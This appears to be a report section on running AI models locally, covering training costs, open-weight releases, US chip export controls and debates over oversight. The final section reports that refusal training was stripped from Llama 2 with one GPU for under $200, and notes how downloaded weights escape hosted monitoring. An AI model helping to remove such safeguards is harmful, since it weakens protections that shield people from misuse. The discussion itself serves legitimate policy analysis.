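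A home user can run a finished model but can't train a comparable one. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 32-bit running sums, so one card at full speed would need about 109 years. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss 120B took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same card about 740 years.

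Thousands of home computers could share the arithmetic of training a model, but they would struggle to exchange the data. At 100 megabits per second, each machine would take 43 minutes per training step just to send the 32 GB of gradients for a model with 8 billion weights. Training methods that exchange updates less often help, but a data centre's fast links remain a large advantage. Adjusting a finished model takes far less work, and many people do it on a single graphics card.

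Local users therefore depend on companies that choose to give models away, and those companies can stop. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's servers. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models but not of others, such as Qwen3-Max. Neither company can take back copies people have already downloaded, so if releases stopped, local users would still have the existing models, though these would become outdated.

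### How export rules treat the two kinds of chip

The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, chiefly to China, and its main measure is total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, without skipping zeros, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Multiplying by the bits stops a maker from passing or failing the test just by quoting a narrower format. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the present categories. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres needs a licence only if its TPP is 4,800 or more, while data-centre chips can need one at lower values. The makers' ratings give these results:

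| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop NPU at Microsoft's threshold | 40 × 8 | 320 |
| RTX Spark (if its rating counts skipped zeros) | 500 × 4 | 2,000 |
| RTX 5090 D, Nvidia's version for China | 1,188 × 4 | 4,750 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,700 |
| H200 | 990 × 16 | 15,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 |
| Rubin | 17,500 × 8 | 140,000 |

Phones and laptops are far below the export limit. The RTX 5090 exceeds it, so exporters can't freely send the card to mainland China, and Nvidia designed the 5090 D to fall just under the limit. According to Lenovo Press, US rules also prevent the sale of a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q, in some countries.

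TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, so it is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a language model for one user. The first 5090 D had the same 32 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as the standard card, so it would generate text almost as fast. Its successor, the V2, has 24 GB and a quarter less bandwidth. An RTX Spark computer has less than half the 5090 D's TPP but can hold much larger models. TPP is a better measure for training and for serving many users, where arithmetic matters more.

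The US has both loosened and tightened its policy on data-centre chips in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing exports to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, but the B200 meets neither.

In November it tightened control over remote use. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could legally use chips in another country that it could not import (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). In its press release on the new rule, the bureau gives closing this route as the purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

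- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H200s, 330 B200s or 86 Rubins.
- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
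- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

The rule also formally removes a 2025 control on exporting model weights, which the government never enforced and which exempted published weights. Anyone abroad can therefore still download an open-weight model. But many of the strongest open models, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, come from Chinese companies, according to Epoch AI's data. If the rule leaves those companies with less computing power, home users, including those in the United States, may get fewer new models to run.

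Controls on gaming cards are harder to enforce because shops sell them one at a time. In October 2026 a customer of Micro Center, an American chain, reported having to show photo ID and sign a promise that a PC with an RTX 5090 would never leave the country. TechSpot doubts that the form is enforceable, particularly if the buyer sells the PC years later.

Private contracts limit use too. Nvidia's licence for its GeForce software barred customers from using it in data centres, except for blockchain work. This pushed them towards more expensive chips such as the V100 (Digital Trends' *Nvidia's updates EULA to ban the use of gamer-oriented GPUs*). The restriction affects a small company that wants to rent out cheap gaming cards, but not people who use one card at home.

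### Control and oversight

Supporters of local models argue that running models on personal devices spreads power. A few companies host the leading models and can decide which questions to answer, what to record and whom to exclude, and a government can order them to block a topic or hand over conversations. It is much harder for a company or government to exert this control over copies of a model stored on millions of laptops.

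The argument is stronger for using AI than for producing it, because a few companies still train the models and a few others make the chips and memory. A downloaded model also keeps any censorship its developer trained into it. DeepSeek's R1, for example, avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. But because its weights were public, the American company Perplexity could retrain it to discuss them and release the result in February 2025.

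Critics worry about this freedom because the same method removes safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues trained most of the refusals out of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one GPU and less than $200. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, suspend an account, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can do any of these things reliably. Hosted monitoring is imperfect and lets the provider read private conversations, but it can reveal a pattern of abuse. Nobody can count the misuse of local models, so neither side has good evidence of how common it is.

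A dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model could reach gaming cards within a year or two, if someone releases a suitable model. This delay protects against some threats. Defenders who have the best models first can find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. The delay helps less with knowledge that stays dangerous however good the defender's model is, such as how to make a biological weapon. It gives governments time to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, but doesn't remove the danger.

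Consumer hardware also limits the scale of misuse. A single gaming card can run a few agents, but running thousands requires a data centre, whose owner can check on its customers. This limit does not prevent misuse that needs only one good answer to do harm.

Stricter control of consumer chips would be a clumsy way to deal with these risks. It would affect millions of people who play games or edit video, while anyone determined to misuse an open-weight model could rent a server to run it. Controls are more effective when a developer is deciding whether to release the weights and can still test how the model behaves with its safeguards removed.
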